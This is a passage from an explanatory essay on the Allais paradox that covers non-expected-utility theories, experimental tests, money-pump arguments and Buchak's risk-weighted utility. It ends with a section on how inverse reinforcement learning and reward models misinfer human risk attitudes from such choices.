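In 1982 the economist Mark Machina proposed a way to drop the independence axiom without choosing a weighting function. If preferences change smoothly from one lottery to another, a person behaves like an expected-utility maximiser when the changes are small, but the utility function that describes this behaviour can differ across the probability triangle. Machina suggested that people become more averse to risk as the lotteries on offer get better. The indifference lines are then steeper near a sure million than near a lottery that will probably pay nothing, which is the fanning out that the Allais choices require.

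The hypothesis that indifference lines fan out everywhere is too strong. It implies that improving an outcome two options share never makes people more willing to take risks. But in Blavatskyy's 2013 experiment, described earlier, people became more cautious when the shared outcome got worse, so the reverse of the Allais pattern was far more common than the Allais pattern. Tversky and Kahneman likewise conclude from earlier studies that the lines fan in as well as out, and that they depart most from straight lines near the edges of the triangle.

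That experiment counts just as much against cumulative prospect theory. The riskier option lowered the chance of winning anything from 100% to 75% in the first choice and from 50% to 25% in the second. Under the median weighting function, the first drop reduces the decision weight on winning by 0.43 and the second by only 0.13. A person with those weights could show the Allais pattern in this problem but never the reverse, whatever values they placed on the prizes. Machina's general approach can fit the result without assuming fanning out, but then it predicts very little.

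### Disappointment and regret

Other explanations add an emotion to the value of the money. In theories of disappointment, people compare what they get with what they expected from the lottery. Getting nothing from B is very disappointing, because you had a 99% chance of becoming a millionaire. Getting nothing from D is less disappointing, because you probably expected it.

The economist Faruk Gul's version of this idea in effect gives the prize in a single-prize lottery a weight of p/[1 + β(1 − p)], where p is the probability of winning and β is the strength of the aversion to disappointment. If β is 0.5, chances of 20%, 25% and 80% get weights of 0.143, 0.182 and 0.73. Combined with the 0.88 exponent, these weights produce the common-ratio pattern.

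This weight is lower than the probability whenever β is positive, so a disappointment-averse person whose value curve flattens should never pay more than $5 for a 5% chance of $100. Tversky and Kahneman's students valued that chance at $14. Disappointment could still contribute to the Allais choices, but it doesn't explain the attraction of long shots.

Regret theory compares the outcome with what the other option would have paid. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, illustrate it with a formula that David Bell proposed in 1982. If you get y and would have got z from the other option, your utility is

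y + 1 − e^(−λ(y − z))

where λ is positive. The last part is positive when you did better than you would have done, and negative when you did worse. Because it is exponential, a large regret hurts far more than an equally large success pleases.

In the first common-ratio choice, the greatest regret comes from gambling and getting nothing when you could have had $3,000. In the second, if a separate draw decides each lottery, the greatest regret comes from choosing the $3,000 lottery and losing when the other lottery would have paid $4,000. Koch and colleagues find that this formula produces the usual choices in both cases when λ is high enough, such as 0.003.

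The prediction changes when one draw decides both lotteries. In Savage's table of tickets, both options pay the same on 89 tickets, so those tickets leave nothing to regret, and changing what they pay should not affect the choice. Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 156 money managers, using the next day's change in the Dow Jones index as the shared draw.

| Problem | Option | Change below 30 | Change of 30 to 35 | Change above 35 | Share choosing it |
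|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Safer | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 68% |
| First | Riskier | $25,000 | nothing | $75,000 | 32% |
| Second | Safer | nothing | $25,000 | $25,000 | 23% |
| Second | Riskier | nothing | nothing | $75,000 | 77% |

Regret can't be the whole explanation. The two problems differ only in the first range, where both options pay the same, yet 53% of the managers chose the safer option first and the riskier one second. With bets on a Stanford–Berkeley football game, 46% of 98 students did the same.

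Regret theory also allows circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, because how much you would regret an option depends on the alternative. Koch and colleagues make the agent's preferences transitive by having it rank complete descriptions of what it gets and what it would have got, but its choices between ordinary options can still be circular.

### Salience

Salience theory, which the economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer developed in 2012, uses attention instead of emotion to explain why an option's value depends on the alternative. People focus on the states in which the two options pay very different amounts. The theory ranks states by salience, with the most salient ranked 1. A state with probability p and rank r has a weight proportional to p × δʳ, where δ is at most 1 and a lower δ means more selective attention.

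Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Risk and Rationality*, work through Kahneman and Tversky's problem with prizes of 2,400 and 2,500. If δ is 0.7, the weights in the first choice are:

| Riskier option pays | Safer option pays | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2,400 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 2,500 | 2,400 | 33% | 40.9% |
| 2,400 | 2,400 | 66% | 57.3% |

Suppose again that value equals money. The risk of losing 2,400 counts for 0.018 × 2,400, or about 43, and the chance of gaining an extra 100 counts for about 41, so the person narrowly prefers the sure 2,400. Without the distortion, the figures would be 24 and 33, and the person would prefer the riskier option.

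If the shared 66 tickets now pay nothing under both options, the weights stay the same, and so does the choice. But if a separate draw decides each lottery, there is a new state in which the riskier option pays 2,500 and the safer one pays nothing. This state has a probability of about 22% and is the most salient, so the person switches to the riskier option. Like regret theory, salience theory therefore predicts the Allais pattern with separate draws but not with shared ones.

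### Risk or difficult arithmetic?

All these theories treat the choices as a response to risk. A newer explanation is that lotteries are hard to evaluate, so people rely on rough estimates that don't respond enough to differences in probability. Ryan Oprea tested this in 2024 by removing the risk and keeping the arithmetic. Suppose ten of 100 boxes contain $25 each and the rest are empty. A lottery pays the contents of one box chosen at random, while Oprea's riskless version pays the average of all the boxes, which is $2.50 for certain. If probability weighting is an attitude to risk, it should disappear in the riskless version. But according to Imai and colleagues' summary, people showed the same kind of insensitivity to probabilities.

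Critics including Uri Simonsohn and George Wu replied that most of Oprea's participants had made mistakes on questions about the instructions. They argued that participants who made no mistakes did not value the riskless boxes as if they were lotteries. If they are right, the experiment shows that confused people produce prospect-theory patterns, but not that confusion explains every case of those patterns.

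Imai and colleagues cite a separate study that also supports a role for complexity. Oprea and Ferdinand Vieider showed people sample draws from lotteries whose probabilities the participants already knew. The samples added no information, but people's insensitivity to probabilities disappeared. Someone with a settled taste for overweighting small chances would have no reason to change their choices after seeing the samples. These studies concern probability weighting in general, so they bear on the Allais pattern only as far as weighting causes it.

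### Testing the theories against each other

To compare the theories, Bruhin and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which each participant saw every pair of lotteries twice, once with independent draws for the two lotteries and once with a single draw deciding both payoffs. Each lottery's odds were the same both times.

| Theory | Allais pattern with separate draws | Allais pattern with a shared draw |
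|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | No | No |
| Probability weighting | Yes | Yes, equally often |
| Salience or regret | Yes | No |

The Allais pattern appeared in both conditions, which supports probability weighting. But it was more than twice as common with separate draws, which supports salience or regret theory. Neither kind of theory explains both results. Bruhin and colleagues then fitted a model that classified 38% of participants as following cumulative prospect theory, 34% as following salience theory and 28% as maximising expected utility.

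These shares depend on the assumption of exactly three types, and some participants might have fit a fourth theory better. But the classification predicted behaviour the researchers had not used to create it. In a separate task, people sometimes chose one lottery over another and then put a higher value on the one they had rejected. The salience types did this about 1.5 times as often as the others.

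Another experiment tests the role of rank by asking people how much of one prize in a three-prize lottery they would give up for a small increase in another. Under rank-dependent theories, the answer should change abruptly when the third prize overtakes one of the other two, because the decision weights change. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) report that weighting does not depend on rank in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, whose supplement re-examines earlier data. This is a serious problem for rank-dependent theories, because they rely on rank to stop probability weighting from favouring dominated options. Kellen, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling choice paradoxes under risk*, observe that cumulative prospect theory has kept its status despite a growing number of choice paradoxes that contradict it.

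Researchers can use machine learning to compare theories without choosing a few diagnostic problems in advance. In 2021 Joshua Peterson, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues collected choices between nearly 10,000 pairs of lotteries and trained neural networks to find the value and weighting functions that best predicted them. Predictions improved when the functions could vary with both lotteries in a pair. This agrees with Bruhin and colleagues' finding that people don't evaluate each lottery in isolation. However, a model that predicts average choices well may still be wrong about why a particular person chooses A and D.

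Imai and colleagues' meta-analysis covers about 52,000 people in 69 countries. It found that people are almost always less sensitive to changes in probability than expected utility requires, which strongly supports one part of prospect theory. But the size of the effect varies greatly between studies, and the characteristics the researchers recorded explain only about a fifth of this variation. The best single predictor of the estimates was the method of measurement, for example whether people chose between two lotteries or worked through a list of sure amounts. This doesn't prove that the method causes the differences, but if it does, the estimates depend on how the questions were asked as well as on the people answering them.

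## Are the Allais choices irrational?

Savage broke one of his own axioms when he gave Allais's answers over lunch, but his table of 100 tickets later persuaded him that the axiom was right. In each problem, tickets 12 to 100 paid the same whichever option he chose, so both problems came down to tickets 1 to 11, which in his version offered a certain $500,000 or ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million. He preferred the certain $500,000, so he kept his first answer and reversed his second. He still felt "an intuitive attraction" to his original answers, but he wrote that he had "corrected an error".

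The ticket table showed Savage only that his two answers conflicted. He could have changed either one to remove the conflict, and he changed the second because of his preference in the smaller choice over eleven tickets. Dietrich and colleagues argue that this is sound reasoning, because Savage moved from one preference to another without assuming that rationality requires his axiom. For the same reason, it does not establish that anyone else has made an error. Someone who prefers the ten chances in eleven should reverse the first answer, and someone who refuses to consider the eleven tickets separately has no reason to reverse either.

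Allais refused to consider a lottery's chances separately because, as Mongin explains, he thought they can complement one another. The significance of 11 chances in 100 of winning a fortune depends on whether the other 89 win it too, which would guarantee the fortune, or win nothing. Samuelson defended independence with an argument much like Savage's, and Allais replied that this meant judging a lottery as if part of the uncertainty had already been resolved. That leaves out how all the chances combine, which is what a cautious person cares about.

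On this view, certainty and the spread of outcomes matter in themselves. Mongin accepts these as genuine reasons for the Allais choices, but compares them to valuing extra money less as one gets richer, which consistency neither requires nor forbids. They can make the choices permissible without making them compulsory. To show that the choices are irrational, a critic needs to argue that people who make them do badly by their own standards, as the money pump argument tries to do.

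### Paying to undo your own choice

Suppose you have the usual common-ratio preferences. You prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but you prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000.

You hold a ticket with a 25% chance of winning $3,000. For $1, a dealer offers to change the prize to an 80% chance of $4,000. This would give you a 20% chance of $4,000 overall, which you prefer, so you pay. Then your ticket wins. For another $1, the dealer offers to change the prize back to $3,000. You now face a choice between a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, so you pay again. You have spent $2 to get the prize you started with. If your ticket had lost, you would have spent $1 for nothing. (If $1 seems too much to pay, the dealer can charge a cent.)

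This works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. If you foresee that you will switch back, the first swap is worthless and you refuse it. But Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a pump that works on people who do look ahead. With the same numbers, you start with a ticket that has a 25% chance of winning the 80% gamble. You know that if it wins, the dealer will offer to swap the gamble for $3,000 at no charge, and that you will accept. Before the draw, the dealer also offers to make the gamble final for $1. Refusing in effect leaves you with a 25% chance of $3,000, while paying gives you a 20% chance of $4,000, less the $1. You prefer the second option, so you pay.

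| What you do | Ticket loses (75%) | Ticket wins and gamble pays (20%) | Ticket wins and gamble fails (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $1 to make the gamble final | −$1 | $3,999 | −$1 |
| Refuse both offers | $0 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Refuse to pay, then accept the swap | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

Refusing both offers would leave you $1 better off than paying, whatever happens. You paid only because you knew you wouldn't keep refusing.

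Allais's own problem needs a different pump, because someone who chooses A and D may have no settled preference between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Gustafsson adapts one from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. A coin toss gives you option C (an 11% chance of $1 million) on heads and option B (Allais's risky alternative to the sure million) on tails. After the toss, the dealer will offer to exchange C for D, or B for A, for $2. With the Allais preferences, you will accept either exchange. Before the toss, your chances are these:

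| Plan | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep C or B | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Exchange for D or A | 5% | 50% | 45% |

The exchanges cost $2 and leave your overall odds unchanged. You can see this in advance, so you would pay the dealer $1 to go away, even though you could have kept your original position for free. Gustafsson points out that Buchak, who defends the Allais choices, accepts a stronger dominance principle than the one this pump uses. Buchak therefore has to reject some other part of the argument.

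### What the argument assumes

Besides the dominance principle, Gustafsson's pumps depend on these assumptions:

- If you prefer one thing to another, you would pay at least some tiny amount to get it.
- You choose now by predicting what you will choose later.
- What it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what can still happen, and not on what might have happened earlier.
- It is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could have kept for free.
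- If a set of preferences would force you to be irrational in some possible situation, the preferences are irrational even if you never meet that situation.

The last assumption matters because hardly anyone will meet such a dealer. Without it, the argument shows only that the Allais preferences would lose people money in strange circumstances. The assumptions also support only a weak form of independence, which forbids outright reversals of preference. Gustafsson also needs completeness, transitivity and further dominance principles to derive the full axiom.

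The assumption about paying is open to challenge too. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz questions whether being exploitable has to be a sign of irrationality, partly because some pumps work only if the exploiter is persistent. Paying to restrict yourself can also be sensible, as when someone pays a friend to hold their car keys before a party because of what they expect to want later. But alcohol changes what that person wants, whereas winning a draw doesn't change how much you want $3,000 or tell you anything new about the gamble, so a conflict between your present and later choices is harder to excuse.

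### Sticking to a plan, and counting the past

An agent can also avoid exploitation by deciding to refuse both offers and keeping to that decision. In *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments*, Rabinowicz observes that a logically competent agent can be exploited only if its decision-making is disunified. The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed unifying it through what he called resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts the best plan at the start and carries it out, even at points where it would otherwise choose differently. In the common-ratio pump, it keeps the gamble after winning the draw and pays nothing.

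Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all:

- If you follow the plan while preferring to abandon it, you act against your own overall preference. You adopted the plan because a 20% chance of $4,000 seemed better than a 25% chance of $3,000, but after the draw you are no longer choosing between those.
- If adopting the plan changes your preferences, you escape the pump by giving up the preferences it was meant to criticise.
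- If adopting the plan makes you unable to abandon it, you have an extra option that the original story did not include, and the dealer could charge for it.
- If you have a separate, higher-level wish to be steadfast, that wish should already be part of your overall preferences.
- If you value keeping to plans for its own sake, it is hard to see why, once the reasons for the plan have lapsed.
- If you keep to a plan only when you don't prefer to abandon it, you are no safer here, because you do prefer to abandon it.

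The objection to acting against your preference assumes that we should judge rationality one choice at a time. McClennen rejects that assumption, so the objection is less decisive than it looks. A resolute agent finishes with more money than one who pays for commitments. But after winning the draw, it must turn down a guaranteed $3,000 that it would rather have, because of a 75% chance of losing that it no longer faces.

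Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argues that risks you have borne still count in your choice after they have failed to materialise. Having come through a 75% chance of getting nothing, you should compare the options as you did beforehand, as a 20% chance of the gamble's prize and a 25% chance of $3,000. You then still prefer the gamble, so the dealer has nothing to sell you. Machina's example is a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. The daughter wins the toss. The son argues that since his mother prefers a toss to just giving his sister the treat, she should toss again. The mother can reasonably reply that he has had his chance.

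The example is convincing because the mother owed her son a fair chance and gave him one, whereas nobody owes anything to the 75 losing tickets in a money lottery. Gustafsson calls a similar concern for lost opportunities a sunk-cost error. Machina also needs a rule for which past risks count. Anyone offered a certain $3,000 has already survived countless other risks, and if all of those counted, it isn't clear that anything would still be certain enough to explain the usual choice. The money pumps therefore don't refute the Allais preferences outright, but a defender of those preferences must pay for commitments, act against a present preference or find a principled way to let the past matter.

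### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

Buchak developed the fullest defence of such preferences in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. It starts from another way of writing expected utility, which *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) sets out. Take the utility of the worst outcome, then add each possible improvement, multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. This gives the same total as before. Buchak then applies a risk function, r, to those chances:

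REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

The outcomes run from worst to best, and P₂ is the chance of getting x₂ or better. The function r rises from 0 to 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) is less than p, the agent discounts improvements that may not happen but counts the guaranteed minimum at full value.

Buchak uses the same mathematics as the rank-dependent models psychologists use to describe choices, but she interprets it differently. In her view, someone with this risk function isn't misjudging probabilities. She argues that an agent's desires and beliefs don't settle how much a chance of doing better is worth compared with a risk of doing worse, and that rational people can weigh the two differently.

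Suppose r(p) = p², which values a lottery at the average utility of the worse of two independent plays. Let u(0) = 0 and u(1m) = 1, and leave u(5m) unspecified.

| Option | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 1 |
| B: 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million | 0.99² + 0.10² × [u(5m) − 1] = 0.9701 + 0.01u(5m) |
| C: 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11² = 0.0121 |
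| D: 10% chance of $5 million | 0.10² × u(5m) = 0.01u(5m) |

The agent prefers A to B if u(5m) is below 2.99, and D to C if u(5m) is above 1.21. Any value in between produces the Allais pattern, including 2, which makes $5 million twice as good as $1 million.

The same risk function can't produce the common-ratio pattern. Let the utility of $3,000 be 1 and the utility of $4,000 be y. Choosing a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000 requires 0.8² × y to be less than 1, so y must be below 1.5625. Choosing a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000 requires 0.2² × y to be more than 0.25², so y must be above 1.5625. Any other power of p fails in the same way, but the average of p and p² produces the pattern if y is between about 1.30 and 1.39. Buchak's theory permits both kinds of violation, but a particular attitude to risk may lead to only one of them.

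### Objections to Buchak's theory

The money pumps apply here too. *REU maximizers choose dominated options* argues this using a character called Rhoda, whose prizes are in units of utility, so a declining value of money can't explain her caution. Her safer option pays 1,000 units on tickets 1 to 11. Her riskier one pays nothing on ticket 1 and 2,000 units on tickets 2 to 11. Suppose that r(p) = p². If the other 89 tickets pay 1,000 units under both options, the safer option is worth 1,000 and the riskier one 990.1. If those tickets pay nothing, the values are 12.1 and 20. Rhoda therefore prefers the safer option in the first case and the riskier one in the second, and a dealer could exploit this with the coin toss described above.

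Buchak replies that an agent can either take its later choices into account or stick to a plan, and that a bad result over time doesn't make any of the individual choices irrational. Gustafsson cites her and the philosopher David Gauthier for the version of resolute choice in which an agent follows a plan it would rather abandon. Her reply therefore depends on whether that version is defensible.

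Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, agree with Buchak that expected utility rules out reasonable attitudes to risk. But they object that her theory violates a principle called betweenness, which says that if two options are equally good, a random choice between them is just as good. With r(p) = p², a sure 1 unit and an even chance of 4 units are both worth 1. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives a 25% chance of 4 units, a 50% chance of 1 unit and a 25% chance of nothing, which is worth only

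0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3 = 0.75

The agent is indifferent between the two options, yet would give up almost a quarter of a unit to avoid having a coin choose between them. Buchak could answer that the coin changes the spread of possible results, which is what her agent cares about. That answer is consistent, but it is odd to give up anything to avoid the coin. This objection is stronger than the money pumps because it involves no sequence of choices.

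A more familiar complaint is that cautious agents lose out in the long run. Suppose Rhoda can take 1 unit for certain or toss a coin for 3 units. The toss is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 to her, so she refuses it. But a package of 100 such tosses is worth about 141.5 units to her, compared with 100 for certain, so she accepts the package. Buchak's theory therefore agrees with the long-run argument when an agent considers its gambles together. But a life contains many gambles, and if Rhoda should consider all of them together, she will act almost like an expected-utility maximiser whenever the stakes are small. The theory is easier to defend for a single chance at a fortune, as in Allais's problem, than for the small bets that experimenters usually offer.

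### Changing the description of the outcomes

Buchak changes the theory to fit the choices, but one can also keep the theory and describe the outcomes differently. Getting nothing from B might be worse than getting nothing from D, because choosing B means turning down a certain million. If these are different outcomes with different utilities, the contradiction disappears.

How much worse the first one must be depends on how much more someone values $5 million than $1 million. Suppose that u(0) = 0, u(1m) = 1 and u(5m) = 1.5, and that the disappointment of winning nothing in B lowers utility by k. Preferring A to B then requires 0.11 > 0.15 − 0.01k, so k must be more than 4. The disappointment of missing the million would have to be more than four times as great as the pleasure of winning it. If u(5m) is 1.2, k only has to be more than 1. Disappointment can therefore explain the choices of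 someone who sees little difference between $1 million and $5 million, but for many people it would have to be implausibly severe.

A more general worry is that redescribing outcomes could make any choices count as rational. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could say that "A when C was available" is a different outcome from "A when B was available". To prevent this, the philosopher John Broome proposed that we may treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson uses a closely related principle, that two outcomes are the same exactly when rationality requires you to be indifferent between them.

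Under Broome's limit, disappointment counts as part of an outcome because it is reasonable to want to avoid feeling bad. The bare fact that a million was once on offer probably doesn't count. To find out which explains someone's choice, we could ask whether they would still choose A if they were certain to forget the offer. If they wouldn't, they may be maximising expected utility after all, but if they would, redescribing the outcomes doesn't reconcile their choices with expected-utility maximisation. Buchak rejects redescription as a general solution because some people care about the risk itself rather than a feeling it might cause.

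Broome's limit has a drawback too, because it requires a judgement about what people may reasonably care about, whereas decision theory normally leaves an agent's goals to the agent. Redescription is also hard to reconcile with Savage's system, in which an agent must rank every assignment of outcomes to states. One such assignment would give "nothing, after turning down a certain million" in every state, even where no certain million was available.

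### Choosing without a preference

The philosopher Isaac Levi kept independence and gave up the assumption that people can always compare their options. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, describes this as explaining the Allais choices by indeterminate utilities. With u(0) = 0 and u(5m) = 1, an expected-utility maximiser's choices depend on whether u(1m) is above or below about 0.909. But someone may have no exact view of how a million compares with five million. If every value from 0.85 to 0.95 fits what they care about, neither option in either pair has the higher expected utility at all of those values, so they may choose either option in each pair.

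They can then decide on some other basis, such as the worst possible result. This favours A over B, because A can't leave them with nothing. C and D both can, so they might choose D for its larger prize. They would then have chosen A and D without preferring A to B or D to C in the sense that independence restricts.

Levi's account is plausible for people who hesitate, and few of us have a precise utility for a million dollars. It is less plausible for people who firmly prefer A and would pay to keep it, since it denies that they have a firm preference. It also requires giving up completeness, and Gustafsson defends completeness with another money pump. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests that the dispute between Savage and Allais should focus instead on transitivity and the principle that only the final odds matter. Rejecting that principle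 would also block the coin-toss pump, because the exchanges in it are worthless only if options with the same odds are equally good.

### What people accept on reflection

The economist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed a definition of rationality that avoids some of these disputes. On this definition, which Dietrich and colleagues discuss, behaviour is rational for a person if they don't wish to change it after seeing an analysis of it. Savage's first answers were irrational for him in this sense, because he changed them after analysing them. Experimenters have tried to find out whether other people would also change theirs.

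Mongin describes early experiments on whether arguments change people's choices. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business people prepared arguments for both sides and then interviewed them. Many moved towards Savage's position, though the interviewer may have talked them into it. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had each person read an argument against their own first choices and then choose again, without an interview, and 17 of 29 ended with the Allais pattern. In another experiment, Slovic and Tversky asked people to rate the arguments before making any choices, and the ratings favoured one side while the choices favoured the other. The samples were small and the prizes hypothetical, so these results are weak evidence for either side.

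Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) used real payments and first asked people whether they wanted their choices to obey the sure-thing principle. Of the 83% who did, 75% then broke it. When the researchers pointed out the conflict, 34% of these people changed their choices, as Savage had, and 16% gave up the principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that most violations are mistakes. About twice as many people changed their choices as gave up the principle, which supports that conclusion, but roughly half did neither.

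A 2023 replication of Slovic and Tversky's experiment, with 147 participants at the University of Osnabrück, had a different result. Participants made two choices between lotteries on 100 numbered tickets, 75 of which paid the same whatever they chose. Those who had violated the sure-thing principle then read Savage's argument, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's. Everyone chose again, knowing that one of their decisions in the experiment would be played for real money.

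| | Before the arguments | After the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the sure-thing principle | 87 | 86 |
| Violated it | 60 | 61 |

The number of people who obeyed the principle hardly changed, because 32 started to obey it and 33 stopped. Violations had at first split fairly evenly between the Allais pattern and its reverse, but afterwards 50 people showed the Allais pattern and 11 the reverse. The researchers conclude that it can be reasonable to violate the principle.

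The final split exaggerates the support for Allais. More people read his argument than read Savage's, and nobody read an argument for the reverse pattern. Of the 87 people who read Allais's argument, 31 (36%) adopted his choices. Of the 60 who read Savage's, 32 (53%) came to obey the principle. Half of those 32 had started with the reverse pattern, which has no well-known defence. Savage's argument persuaded between 38% and 48% of those who had started with the Allais pattern. So the two arguments seem to have been about equally persuasive to the people they were aimed at.

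Much of the disagreement between the recent experiments comes from differences in what participants were asked. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people whether they wanted to follow a general rule, which is easy to accept before seeing what it forbids. They then showed people who had accepted the rule where their choices broke it, without giving them Allais's reasons for breaking it. In the Osnabrück experiment, participants read an argument about two particular choices, and those who had obeyed the principle were given a reason to stop. They may also have changed their answers to please the experimenters, who presented the arguments as the views of economists. But a significantly larger share of readers followed Savage's argument than followed Allais's, which wouldn't happen if people simply did what they were told. In a related experiment, people also switched about as often after reading both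 arguments as after reading only the one against their own choice.

Neither design can distinguish people who understand the principle and reject it from people who never understood it. Mongin recommends asking people to rate general rules between two rounds of different problems, and giving most weight to people whose final choices match the rules they accept. This would exclude people who merely repeat their earlier choices. It would also test how people choose when they have a rule and can defend it, which is what Allais originally wanted to test.

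## What happens when an AI system infers human utilities from such choices?

An AI system that learns what people want by watching them choose will encounter the Allais choices, whether or not those choices are errors. Engineers build such systems because it is hard to write down everything a person cares about. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's actions and infers the reward function behind them, which scores each step by how good it is for that person.

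The inference needs a behaviour model, an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. According to Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, most methods use one of three. The optimality model assumes that the person always takes a best action. The maximal causal entropy model assumes that the person values varied behaviour as well as reward. The Boltzmann model assumes that the person takes better actions more often:

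P(a) = exp[β × Q(a)] / Σ exp[β × Q(b)]

The sum runs over every available action b. Q(a) is the expected total reward if the person takes action a and then acts as well as possible. If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and if β is large, they nearly always take the best action.

This formula allows for slips, but Q still multiplies the total reward of each possible future by its probability and adds up the results. Q is therefore an expected utility, with total reward as the utility.

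Developers train chatbots with a simpler version of the formula. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward function r to their choices. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the usual assumption, which is known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(person prefers y to z) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(r(y) − r(z))])

An answer that people prefer 73% of the time gets one more unit of reward than its rival. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with a high average reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The raters compared finished answers, not lotteries, so their choices contain no information about their attitudes to risk. But averaging the rewards still implies an attitude to risk, because a 1% chance of losing 100 units cancels a sure gain of one unit.

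This model can fail even without risk. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that no reward function can represent preferences in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Developers usually assume that people compare stretches of behaviour, such as two routes through a task, by adding up the rewards along each one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) predicted real choices better by assuming that people judge each stretch by how far it falls short of the best possible decisions.

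### One person, several risk attitudes

Suppose a system assumes that the utility of a prize of x dollars is x to the power r, so that a lower r means more aversion to risk. It watches someone make the usual common-ratio choices. Taking a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000 requires

3,000^r > 0.80 × 4,000^r

Dividing by 4,000^r gives 0.75^r > 0.80, which is true only if r is below about 0.776. Taking a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000 requires

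0.20 × 4,000^r > 0.25 × 3,000^r

which gives 0.75^r < 0.80, so r must be above 0.776.

A system that observes only one of these choices will detect no inconsistency. But suppose the person also owns a ticket that pays $4,000 if a coin lands heads, and someone offers $1,637 for it, which is what the ticket is worth when r is 0.776. A system that has observed only the choice of the certain $3,000 will sell the ticket, while one that has observed only the choice of the 20% chance will keep it.

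Giving the system both choices and allowing for noise doesn't solve the problem. In Kahneman and Tversky's data, 80% of people took the certain prize and 35% took the 25% chance of the smaller prize. If we fit the Boltzmann formula to these figures, with r and β free, the best fit predicts 75% and 57%. It predicts the wrong majority for the second choice because the difference in expected utility has the same sign in both choices. The fit also doesn't determine r, because someone with an r of 0.5 who makes many slips would give the same answers as someone with an r of 0.7 who makes few.

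Over a wider range of questions, the inferred attitude varies even more. Tversky and Kahneman's 25 students, described earlier, stated sure amounts that they found as good as various chances of winning $100. Each median answer implies a value of r:

| Chance of winning $100 | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good sure amount | $14 | $25 | $36 | $52 | $78 |
| Implied r | 1.52 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

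A system that asked only about 5% chances would conclude that the typical student is risk-seeking, while one that asked only about 95% chances would conclude that the student is strongly risk-averse. If the second system used its r of 0.21 to value a 5% chance of $100, its answer would be less than a hundredth of a cent, whereas the students valued that chance at $14.

### When a wrong behaviour model does no harm

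Misspecification, a mismatch between the behaviour model a system assumes and the way the person really chooses, does not always lead to a wrong reward function. Skalse and Abate suppose that a system with unlimited data finds a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour under the system's assumed model. They ask whether this function agrees with the person's true one. The two functions agree on a weak standard if they make the same policies optimal, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation, and on a strict standard if they rank all policies in the same order.

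| Model the system assumes | Departures that preserve the best policies | Departures that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any behaviour in which the best actions are always the most likely | Only a different β |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | Only a different weight on varied behaviour |

The Boltzmann model can't explain the Allais pattern as slips, even on the weak standard, which allows slips to follow almost any pattern. Whatever rewards we assign to $3,000 and $4,000, someone with common-ratio preferences can't usually be taking the better option in both choices.

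A system could fit both choices by adding a reward for picking a sure thing, because a reward function can depend on the action as well as the result. But enough such rewards could fit any behaviour, which is also the problem with redescribing outcomes to rescue expected utility.

Skalse and Abate also show that none of the three models is robust to a mistake about how much the person discounts future rewards, or about the odds of each action's results. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for X and −1 for Y average zero, and so do rewards of 1,000 and −1,000. A system that puts the odds at 50% can't tell these reward functions apart. If the true chance of X is 51%, the averages are 0.02 and 20, which could justify very different behaviour. Probability weighting likely creates a similar problem, because someone who treats an 80% chance as if it were 61% acts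 much like a person facing different odds.

A follow-up paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures the error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the true and inferred functions rank all policies the same way. If the system is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or the odds, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, which is already very large. If its record of the person's behaviour is even slightly inaccurate, the error under the Boltzmann and maximal causal entropy models is not guaranteed to be below 1.

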